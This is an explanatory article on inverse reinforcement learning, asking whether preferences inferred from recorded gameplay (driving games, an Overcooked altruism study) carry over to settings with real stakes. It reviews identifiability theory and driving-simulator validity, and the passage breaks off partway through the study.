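# Do intentions inferred from human gameplay transfer to real-world stakes?

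## What it means to infer intentions from play

Inferring intentions from play means using recordings of people playing games to work out what they want, usually so that a machine can act on the answer. Games suit this purpose because the software can record everything players see and every button they press, cheaply and without endangering anyone. This safety is also a problem, because players risk little in a game, while the machine may later work in a kitchen or on a road, where its choices can cost people money, hurt them or kill them. Whether people's wants in play still describe them in those settings is partly a question about machine learning, but more a question about people.

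### Copying what players do, and inferring what they want

A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and did during a task, which engineers use as training data. For example, a demonstration might be two minutes of a driving game, stored as a series of pictures with the player's steering command for each. The simplest use of demonstrations is imitation learning, which trains a system to take the actions people took in the same situations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "imitation learning" more broadly, for every method that learns from demonstrations, and calls copying the demonstrated actions "behaviour cloning".

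Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what the player wanted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns each situation or outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the system learns by trial and error how to collect the highest total. IRL instead starts from behaviour and infers the reward function the player seems to be pursuing. The textbook gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A robot that only copies the expert's turns can fail at the first junction the expert never visited, but one that has inferred a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the recordings.

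Features here are measurable properties of a situation, such as speed limits and stop signs, to which a reward function gives weights. The reward at any moment of driving is the sum of the weights of the features present. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used a small highway simulator whose features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, with zero distance counting as a collision. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. After "nice" driving, which put avoiding collisions first, the method gave collisions a weight of −0.077 and the right-hand lane a weight of +0.032. After "nasty" driving, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a weight of +0.234.

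Much of the current interest in gameplay concerns skill, the ability to do something whatever the reason for doing it, rather than intentions. Developers train general game-playing systems such as SIMA 2 and NitroGen, both covered in the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), partly on recordings of human play. Skill can also transfer from a game to a physical robot. For *From Gameplay to Policy* (2026), researchers trained a model on ten hours of people playing a kitchen game with their bare hands, then gave a humanoid robot as few as five demonstrations of each new task. With so few demonstrations, the robot picked up and placed objects, poured, and used tools more successfully than it did without the game data. The researchers did not need to know whether the players cared about cooking or about anyone who might eat the food.

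### Ten seconds and a bystander

Suppose a player is racing through a city against the clock. The road bends around a square where a computer-controlled bystander is standing. The player cuts straight across the square, knocks the bystander down and finishes ten seconds sooner.

The player's intention is what the player means to bring about by the act, which here is an earlier finish. Knocking the bystander down may not be part of it, since the plan would have worked just as well if the bystander had stepped aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a deadlier version of the case, in which a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, in the ordinary sense of the word, though he neither intends nor desires their deaths.

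A motive is what the person cares about that explains the act, such as beating a brother's record or showing off. Anscombe, in *Intention* (second edition, 1963), treats motive as a wider notion than intention. Criminal law also separates the two, since a court can convict without knowing why the accused acted. A preference is a ranking of outcomes. A player who cuts across a square to finish ten seconds sooner, knowing this will knock down a bystander, ranks that outcome above finishing ten seconds later with the bystander still standing. Skill is the ability to keep to a chosen path across the square at speed. A clumsy player who meant to miss the bystander could produce much the same recording.

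IRL's output is closest to a preference, with numbers for how much each outcome matters to the player. If the reward function subtracts one point for every second lost and *h* points for hitting the bystander, the player's choice fits any *h* below ten. A penalty that small is low for hitting a real person, but perhaps high for hitting a game character.

A player who drives through bystanders may be indifferent to harm. The player may instead want points in a game that rewards speed, and would drive around the square if time didn't count. A curious player may want to see whether the bystander jumps out of the way, and may never do it again. The most ordinary explanation is that the player believes, correctly, that nobody gets hurt. This possibility makes it hard to infer what players want from their behaviour alone. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia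 of Philosophy sets out, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. A change in belief can therefore change what someone does without changing their attitude, so a player with a normal horror of running people over may still run over bystanders in a game.

The number of collisions alone can't show whether a driver seeks collisions or just doesn't mind them. Abbeel and Ng recorded two driving styles with the same collision rate, 0.06 on their measure. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back on to hit cars. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any that were in the way. Their method could separate the two because the rest of the driving differed. For the swerving driver, the collision weight was the largest positive weight they printed,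 while for the middle-lane driver it was about one eighty-sixth of the weight on the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng don't claim that these are the true weights, though. Their theory guarantees only a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's.

### Where the inference can fail

Getting from a recording to a well-behaved machine takes three steps, and each can fail while the other two hold.

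Engineers who infer a player's motive from recorded play may conclude that the player is callous when the player was curious, even if the inferred motive matches the recordings well. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), by Tran, Bui and Mai, reviews models of how people choose routes and daily activities. Tran, Bui and Mai point out that a model can reproduce the paths travellers take today without having recovered their preferences, and can then give poor forecasts of what they will do when the city introduces a toll or closes a road.

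Another step is to infer a person's motive when the stakes are real from their motive in play. This step can fail even if the motive in play was inferred correctly. The "nasty" driver in the highway simulator was trying to hit cars, so a positive collision weight correctly describes those two minutes of driving, but it would be wrong to expect the same researcher to try to hit cars on a real road.

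IRL research mostly assumes that an expert pursues the same reward in every environment. This makes sense within the field, because a learned reward can, in principle, carry over to a new environment where copied actions would be useless. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) showed how to choose the environments in which to watch an expert, so that such a reward can be learned from up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods needed. Their environments differ in their dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation, while the expert's reward stays the same. That assumption is harmless for a robotics laboratory that varies the friction of a table, but a person may not pursue the same reward in a driving game as on a real road.

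The change on that road has two possible explanations. The player's concern for people may be constant and have had nothing to apply to in the game, or play may loosen the concern itself, as when someone gets into the part of a gangster. The difference matters to engineers as well as psychologists, because if the concern is constant, the mistake lies in the feature. Someone labelled it "hits a person" when the player was responding to "hits a drawn figure". Separate features for the two would at least stop the machine from treating them alike, although it would have learned nothing about people from the game.

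The remaining step is from the inferred motive to what a machine does in deployment, when it performs real tasks with real consequences. A machine with an excellent reward function may still fail to detect a pedestrian in the rain. A machine that copies demonstrations has another weakness, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls "covariate shift". Small errors carry the machine into situations that the demonstrations rarely or never contained, where it makes larger errors. Conversely, a machine with a badly wrong motive might do no damage. A delivery robot that has learned *h* below ten would run someone down to save ten seconds, unless its builders have fitted an emergency brake that ignores the reward function.

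### What it would mean for play and reality to agree

"People behave the same in games as in life" can mean at least three things. Suppose three drivers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each get 100 chances to save ten seconds by taking a shortcut that knocks someone over, first in a game and then with a real cart in a yard, where the collision would bruise a real worker. The table shows how many times each driver takes the shortcut, and the average when it saves twenty seconds instead. The three lower rows show alternative possible results for the yard.

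| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Average at twenty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Yard, if only the level agrees | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Yard, if only the ranking agrees | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Yard, if only the response agrees | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Agreement in level means that people on average take the shortcut equally often in both settings, here 30 times in 100. Agreement in ranking means that people who take the shortcut more often than others in the game also do so in the yard, so Cleo stays the most reckless and Ana the most careful. Agreement in response means that a change in circumstances shifts choices by the same amount in both settings, here ten more shortcuts when the saving doubles. As the rows show, any one of these can hold without the others.

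A machine that has to settle the trade-off by itself needs the level. If it learns a rate of 30 in 100 from the game and people with real stakes choose 3 in 100, it knocks over ten times as many workers as it should. Ranking is enough for deciding whom to learn from or for fitting a machine to its owner. An engineer could pick Ana's recordings as the careful ones, but would need evidence from outside the game to know how careful she is in the yard. A designer who wants to predict the effect of a change, such as how many collisions a warning sound would prevent, needs the response.

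Researchers who test driving simulators have argued over similar distinctions for decades. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) calls a simulator absolutely valid when it yields the same measurements as driving on the road, and relatively valid when it yields the same differences between conditions. Absolute validity thus corresponds to level, and relative validity to response. The paper says that relative validity is usually enough for comparing designs, but that setting the threshold at which a driver-assistance system intervenes requires absolute validity. It compared five simulators at the carmaker Daimler with a real car, using tasks that drivers perform on a dashboard system, and found that all five had useful relative validity and that some measures had good absolute validity. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* similarly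 concludes that, across the field, driving in a simulator approximates driving on the road but doesn't exactly replicate it.

Neither result provides much evidence about whether drivers would rank in the same order in a simulator and on the road. Klüver and colleagues tested a separate group of 50 to 53 people in each simulator and in the car, so no driver's scores could be compared across settings. Kotilainen's Finnish thesis, *Ajosimulaattorin Validiteetti* (2014), did compare individuals, and a set of simulator measures explained 64% of the differences between drivers in the quality of their driving on the road. That is encouraging, but the strongest predictors were steering movements and sideways acceleration, which seem to reflect skill more than motive.

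Economists also have a weaker standard, which requires only that an effect have the same direction in both settings. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory studies need no more than this. They borrow a notation in which a choice *Y* depends on one circumstance *X*₁ and on everything else, *X*\*. For a change in *X*₁ to have an effect of the same size in the laboratory and outside, its influence must be separable from *X*\* (and, in the version they cite, linear). For the effect to have the same direction, *X*\* must not reverse it. Here, *X*₁ is the seconds saved, and *X*\* includes the stakes. In the row where only the ranking agrees, the direction holds because doubling the saving still leads to more shortcuts, though one more instead of ten. That may be enough for a theory of behaviour, but a robot deciding whether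 saving ten seconds justifies a bruise needs the size of the effect.

### Stakes and realism

Stakes are what the person or others really gain or lose by a choice, beyond points in the game. They are different from realism, though the two are easy to confuse because a crash in a convincing simulator feels as if it ought to matter. Some of Daimler's volunteers sat in a full-size Mercedes inside a moving dome with a 360-degree view, and they ran no risk of hitting anyone. A choice can also have high stakes without a vivid setting, since a tick on an organ donor form may decide whether a stranger lives.

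Making a driving simulator more physically realistic does not reliably make people drive more as they would on the road. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers performed better, or found the simulation more realistic, when the simulator reproduced 60 to 70% of the car's sideways motion than when it reproduced all of it.

Simulations can also have real stakes that nobody planned, such as nausea. In one helicopter simulator study, 67% of the pilots who reported simulator sickness changed how they flew to avoid unpleasant manoeuvres. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method with no feature for nausea would probably attribute these pilots' gentle turns to concern for the aircraft. Tournament prize money is also a real stake, as is the time a teammate loses when another player sabotages the match.

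Stakes are hard to isolate because so much else changes between a game and the world. Steven Levitt and John List, the economists whose criticism of laboratory experiments Kessler and Vesterlund answer, list five differences: stakes, scrutiny, anonymity, context and the kind of people who take part. Daimler's road test had a professional driving instructor in the passenger seat and the experimenter in the back, which might make anyone drive more carefully. A clean test of stakes would keep the screen, the task and the onlookers the same and change only the consequences of the choice.

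## What can and cannot be inferred from play in theory

When an engineer infers a reward function from recorded play, other reward functions might have produced the same recording. How many depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the player and on how far the machine's future environment differs from the game.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case. The player always acts optimally, and the reward depends only on the current situation. The engineer knows how every action changes the situation and knows the player's whole policy, meaning what the player would do in each of a finite number of situations. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed discount factor.

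Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a player's policy optimal. In every situation, the player's usual action must lead to at least as much total reward as trying any other action once and then returning to the policy. A reward function that gives every situation the same reward, such as zero, fits every possible behaviour because no action can then beat any other.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the engineer, not the player. The player who always cuts across the square saves ten seconds but incurs a penalty of *h* points for hitting the bystander. Cutting across beats driving round by 10 − *h* points, a margin that grows as *h* falls. Used alone, the rule would select the lowest *h*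 the engineer allows. If that value is negative, a driver in a hurry would be misread as one who enjoys hitting people.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding five to each, changes no choice. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "representational" in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They call ambiguity "experimental" when the player never faces a situation where two candidate rewards would lead to different acts. An engineer can reduce experimental ambiguity by changing the game, for example by varying how much time cutting across saves. If a player cuts across whenever that saves more than six seconds and drives round whenever it saves less, then *h* is about six.

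### Wants and mistakes

Real players make mistakes, some of them systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without knowing how that person errs. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and so represents all the person's rationality, biases and slips. The observer sees only the policy.

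Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, even a complete record of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the driving game, one such explanation is that the player wants nothing and cuts across the square by reflex. Another is that he wants, for its own sake, to do exactly what he does in each situation, and does it perfectly. A third is that he hates doing each of those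 things and always chooses the worst option open to him. These explanations are short because they add little to the player's policy (what he does in each situation), which every explanation has to reproduce.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward and using a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. If a driver sometimes hits people, the explanation that the driver wants to hit them and mostly fails is about as simple as the explanation that the driver wants to spare them and sometimes fails.

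These results assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The second assumption is needed because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, arguing partly from how oddly human biases vary from one purchase to the next.

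Despite this result, people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". An engineer inferring a player's intentions has to supply some too, even after watching the player in more environments.

### The noisy-choice model and the bystander

Researchers often assume that people choose with some randomness but pick an option more often the better it is for them. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of *b* times its value, where *b* measures how consistently the person chooses. When *b* = 0, the person picks at random, and when *b* is large, the person almost always picks the best option.

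With two options, the model reduces to a statement about log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of doing something divided by the probability of not doing it. For the player at the square,

log-odds of hitting the bystander = *b*(*g* − *sw*).

Here *g* is the gain from the shortcut and *w* is the weight the player puts on really harming someone, both in units of ten seconds. The number *s* is how real the harm seems to the player, from 0 (wholly imaginary) to 1 (as real as harm on a road).

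Suppose *b* = 2, *g* = 1 and the player hits the bystander in 73% of trials. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So 2(1 − *sw*) = 1, which gives *sw* = 0.5. In the earlier units, the player treats hitting the bystander as a loss of five seconds.

To predict what the player would do on a real road, the engineer sets *s* to 1 and leaves *b*, *g* and *w* unchanged. The prediction therefore depends on how the engineer first split 0.5 between *s* and *w*.

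| *s* in the game | *w* | Hits in the game | Hits when the harm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 73% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 73% | about 1.5 in 100 million |

In the top row, the player is as dangerous as his play suggests. In the bottom row, he would give up 100 seconds to avoid hurting someone, and the log-odds on a real road are 2(1 − 10) = −18. The resulting probability of 1.5 in 100 million is not a realistic forecast, because drivers lose concentration far more often than that and the model doesn't account for it. But the probabilities in the two rows differ by a factor of nearly 50 million, even though the player's recorded conduct is identical.

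More recordings from the same game don't help separate *s* from *w*. If the player hits the bystander *k* times in *n* trials, the probability of that sequence of choices is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of a hit on each trial. Since *p* depends on *s* and *w* only through their product, any given recording has the same probability under every row of the table. With 100 trials, the engineer can place *sw* between about 0.28 and 0.72 with 95% confidence. With 10,000 trials, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52, but *s* could still be 1 or 0.05.

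Varying the time saved is more useful, though it doesn't solve this problem either. The log-odds of a hit rise in a straight line as *g* rises, with slope *b*, and cross zero where *g* equals *sw*. The engineer can use this to estimate *b* instead of assuming it. That matters because *b* = 1 and *sw* = 0 would also produce hits in 73% of trials when *g* = 1. But all five versions of the player hit the bystander half the time when the shortcut saves five seconds and 95% of the time when it saves twenty.

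Gameplay can also misrank people. Say Ana hits the bystander in 50% of trials and Cleo in 73%, so that *sw* is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Cleo. If both have the same *s*, Ana is the more careful driver in reality too. But Ana may get absorbed in games, with *s* = 0.2 and *w* = 5, while Cleo never forgets that the bystander is a drawing, with *s* = 0.05 and *w* = 10. Ana would then hit a real person about once in 3,000 chances and Cleo almost never. Agreement in ranking fails even though each woman's concern for people is the same in the game and in reality.

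Some comparisons can still be inferred from play. If a player treats hitting the bystander as equivalent to losing five seconds and hitting a dog as equivalent to losing two and a half, and both harms seem equally unreal to the player, then *s* cancels and the player minds hitting a person twice as much as hitting a dog. A recording of play cannot show whether people discount imagined harms equally.

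### How much ambiguity is left when the model is right

The square involves one choice, but in a whole game each choice affects later ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what the Boltzmann model leaves undetermined in such a game. The paper assumes a finite game with known rules, a known discount factor, a known *b*, unlimited data, and a player who chooses as the model prescribes. The reward can depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation. Under these conditions, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if two operations, alone or combined, turn one into the other.

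One operation, potential shaping, assigns each situation *x* an arbitrary number Φ(*x*) and adds γΦ(*x*′) − Φ(*x*) to the reward whenever the player moves from *x* to *x*′, where γ is the discount factor. In a driving game, for example, this could give the player a bonus for entering a certain square and take it back when the player leaves. The bonus cancels on every route, so nobody can tell from the driving whether the player likes being in the square. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping from finite games to ones with continuous quantities such as position and speed, as long as the rules of the game stay fixed.

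The other operation, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. If the bystander jumps clear half the time when the player cuts across, a player who loses ten points for a hit and nothing for a miss loses five on average. So do a player who dislikes the shortcut itself and loses five either way, and a player who loses ten points only for a miss. All three drive identically under these odds, but on a street where nobody has time to jump, their average losses would be ten, five and zero.

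The leftover ambiguity does no harm within the original game. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann player rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the game's dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. If the dynamics change in even one situation, this guarantee no longer holds, and some of the reward functions that fit the recordings are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any game where actions affect what happens next.

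These results are worst cases. Skalse and Abate show that badly wrong reward functions fit the data, but a sensible algorithm may seldom pick one. The result about changed dynamics also relies on the reward depending on the state that follows an action. If it doesn't, S′-redistribution cannot change the reward function.

### When the model of choice is wrong

Nobody chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model prescribes, so Skalse and Abate also asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward misleads. If all the engineer wants is the best policy in the same environment, the model can be quite crude. It is enough that the player tries every action now and then and takes the best one most often. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the model tolerates only a wrong value of *b*, which stretches or shrinks all the rewards together. (At the square, that protection requires the engineer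 to infer *g* as well. An engineer who fixes *g* at 1 and guesses *b* wrongly will get *sw* wrong.)

A wrong assumption about the dynamics is more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that if the engineer assumes one set of dynamics while the player chooses according to another, the error in the inferred reward can reach half the largest possible distance between reward functions, however small the difference between the two sets of dynamics. An engineer who codes the collision as "a person gets hurt" makes this mistake, because the player doesn't believe that anyone gets hurt.

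Economists usually close this gap by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if this assumption is false, the inferred rewards differ from the true ones even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and predictions about new circumstances can fail.

### Rewards that carry over to new environments

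Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned in one environment can also be valid in others, under certain conditions. The true reward and the learned one must both depend only on the current situation. The environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change the situation, must also be "decomposable", a technical condition that many environments can meet if the player has the option of staying put. A learned reward that produces optimal behaviour in such an environment then produces it under all other dynamics. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any reward that works under all dynamics must depend on the situation alone. In the driving game, this means attaching the penalty to a bystander lying on the ground rather than to a turn of the wheel, so that the penalty still makes sense in a car that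 steers differently.

Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, while training the learner to make its steps harder to distinguish. One part of the classifier represents the reward and another absorbs the potential shaping. In tests where the new environment had very different dynamics, rewards learned this way led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. The experts were computer programs that the researchers had trained on a known reward, so their goals could not differ between the two environments.

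When the reward can also depend on the action, one environment is no longer enough to recover it, but two may be. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that, if the chooser is assumed to be noisy, an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The reward must be the same in all the demonstrations. Other researchers later developed a yes-or-no test for whether two environments are sufficiently different, based on the matrices that describe them.

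That test is enough for an observer who knows the experts' policies perfectly, but it may not be enough for one who has only a finite set of recordings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two situations, one worth 1 to the experts and the other worth 0. In one expert's environment, actions have no influence on where the expert ends up, and in the other's they have very little. The two environments pass the test, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits both experts' behavior almost perfectly, because neither had much chance to show a preference. In a third environment, anyone who reaches the situation worth 1 can choose to stay there, but a machine with the reversed reward usually leaves.

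Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by an angle θ. If the experts fall short of optimal by at most *e* under the learned reward, then a machine that follows this reward in any new environment falls short by at most *e* divided by *k* sin²(θ/2), where *k* is a constant that depends on the problem. sin²(θ/2) drops from 0.5 at 90 degrees to about 0.0076 at 10 degrees, which makes the guarantee about 66 times weaker. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert carries over, with some error, to environments close enough to the original.

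The idea was tested on a grid where wind pushes the traveller off course, with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better in a south wind. However, the constants in the guarantees are large, so the guarantees are weak unless the experts are very nearly optimal under the learned reward.

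The choice of environment matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same reward features and different layouts. A reward taught in one grid works in both, but a reward taught only in the other can fail when the machine changes grids. Villin and colleagues' method chooses environments automatically. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the one that would add the most information. After *n* rounds, the worst error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, however many environments there are. The proof assumes the engineer already knows the relevant features and how noisily the expert chooses.

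### A change in what is at stake

All these guarantees assume that the reward stays the same while something else changes. Fu and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour vary the dynamics, and Cao and colleagues also vary the discount factor. A more patient player gives more weight to later rewards, but learning that the bystander is a real person is a different kind of change.

Suppose an engineer applies the method of Villin and colleagues to the driving game and varies the grip of the tyres and the shape of the square until no doubt about the reward remains. The player knows throughout that this is a game, so *s* stays at, say, 0.05. The engineer ends up knowing precisely that *sw* = 0.5. That number is valid in every other version of the game with the same *s*. On a road the weight is 10, so the theorem's condition that the reward be the same no longer holds.

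One can reasonably keep the assumption of a shared reward by supposing that the player always put a weight of 10 on injuring a real person. Only the consequences of a collision then differ between the game and the real world, which is a change in dynamics rather than reward. But gameplay data can't reveal that weight, because no sequence of button presses in the game leads to a real injury. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited recordings don't constrain the reward for unreachable events. Adding more environments helps only if a real injury is possible in at least one of them.

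Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, both allow for suboptimal experts by adding an error that grows with the expert's shortfall. If the engineer treated the player as a poor demonstrator of how to drive among real people, this error would be so large that the guarantee would be of little use. With *w* = 10, each hit is a net loss of nine units, and the player hits the bystander in 73% of trials. The average shortfall is therefore about 6.6 units, or 66 seconds per encounter, for a shortcut that saves ten seconds.

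The engineer can resolve the ambiguity by learning one of the two quantities from another source. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could do this because they could treat the reward as known, since the players wanted to win. For the driver at the square, an engineer who had learned from choices with real stakes that *w* = 10 could divide 0.5 by 10 to get *s* = 0.05.

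## An experiment that learned altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to apply a motive inferred from a game to another setting. From recorded play, they inferred how much two groups of people cared about helping a fellow player. They then built agents (programs that choose actions) that used these estimates to decide whether to give money away. The money was simulated, so the study doesn't test what happens when the stakes are real. But it does show how much an engineer has to add by hand before a preference inferred from a cooking game can guide a choice about money.

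### An unfair kitchen

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through three paid online platforms; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research describes Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, meaning more willing to put the group's welfare before personal gain, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

Everyone played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Two chefs work side by side, each confined to one half of the room. A chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The chef on the left can leave an onion for the other on the "cooperation bridge", a square between the two halves. Doing so takes time, and a round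 lasts only 60 seconds.

Participants took the easy side in rounds 1 and 3 and the hard side in round 2. They didn't know that the other chef was always a bot. When the bot had the hard side, it called for help with an exclamation mark each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, a randomly chosen half of the participants played with a bot that left onions on the bridge for them, and the rest played with one that never did.

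In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Sharing varied far more within each group than between the groups, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

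The gap between the cultural groups may partly reflect gender. Men shared more than women, and the 2023 version reports that this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. If these figures are right, the different mix of men and women produced a third or more of the raw gap. The researchers still found Latino participants significantly more helpful when they controlled for gender. But they sorted the recordings used to train their agents by ethnicity alone, so the training data included any effect of gender.

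By round 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Participants whom the bot had helped in round 2 now shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in round 1, while those it hadn't helped barely changed. A minute of help therefore changed people's sharing by about as much as the groups had differed in round 1 (0.24 versus 0.14, a ratio of 1.7). This makes it hard to read the round 1 figures as stable values. If generosity can double within minutes in the same game, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same when people are sharing money.

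The stakes were also close to zero. Oliveira and colleagues paid each participant $2 for about ten minutes, whatever the score. A player who shared an onion lost some points and saved the other chef some time, but the points weren't worth any money. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that paying people for each soup might have changed the gap. They also measured only behaviour, not what participants believed about the other chef. The same recording could come from a generous player, a player who suspected the other chef was a bot and wanted to see how it would react, or a player who was tired of the exclamation mark.

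### From recordings to weights

The agents learned from round 1 only. The researchers cut each game into short recordings that began when the player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. This gave them 2,958 recordings, of which 476 ended at the bridge. They sorted these into a Latino set and a White set, and for comparison they made one set with only sharing and one with only cooking.

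Their IRL method starts with an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly corrects it. It trains an agent on this function by ordinary reinforcement learning, then compares how often the agent and the human players reach each situation. It raises the reward for situations the humans reach more often than the agent does, lowers it for those they reach less often, and trains the agent again. After enough repetitions, the agent should behave much like the players, although, according to the theory, other reward functions would also fit the same play.

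The reward function is a small neural network that takes in 18 numbers describing the current moment in the game. These include the chef's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, and the direction the chef is facing. Some are yes-or-no values, such as whether there are onions in the pot, whether there is one on the bridge and whether the other chef is holding one. The researchers chose these features themselves. After training, both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the agent's own pot. The one trained on Latino players assigned a higher value than the other to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

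None of the 18 numbers describes the past, so an agent with these features can't take into account that the other chef helped it a minute ago, although the experiment had just shown that people do. If the researchers had trained on round 3 instead, the method would have had to attribute the extra sharing to a stronger preference for the other chef having onions.

To compare the agents, the researchers calculated a "sharing ratio", the average reward along a path that ends in sharing divided by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. The ratio was highest for the agent trained only on sharing, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking. The recordings should produce this order, so the result is mainly a check that the method worked.

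A harder test used six new kitchens, in which the researchers moved the onion store, the counters and the chef's starting point. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. Without further training, the Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. IRL was designed for this kind of transfer, where the layout changes but the reward stays the same, and the result is a modest success. However, the researchers compared the agents with each other, not with people playing in the new kitchens. Latino players may be more generous only when sharing takes few steps, which the agents would not have learned from a single layout.

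### From onions to money

The more ambitious test was a task called "keep or donate", which lasts 100 steps. The first agent starts with 5 units of money and the second with 2. At every step, each has to spend 1 unit, or 2 units with a probability of 0.2, and the first agent can give one unit to the second. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the second receives 2. On average, the first agent earns about 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it roughly breaks even. The second earns 0.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it soon runs out of money without help.

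The reward function learned from the cooking game was about onions, so Oliveira and colleagues had to translate it for the new task. They did this by hand, as they openly acknowledge. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the weights from the cooking game. Every agent gave a weight of 1 to having the resource itself, while the weight on the other agent having it was 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained one. They then added a penalty of 1 whenever an agent's own balance fell to zero, and let each agent learn by trial and error over 100,000 simulated episodes.

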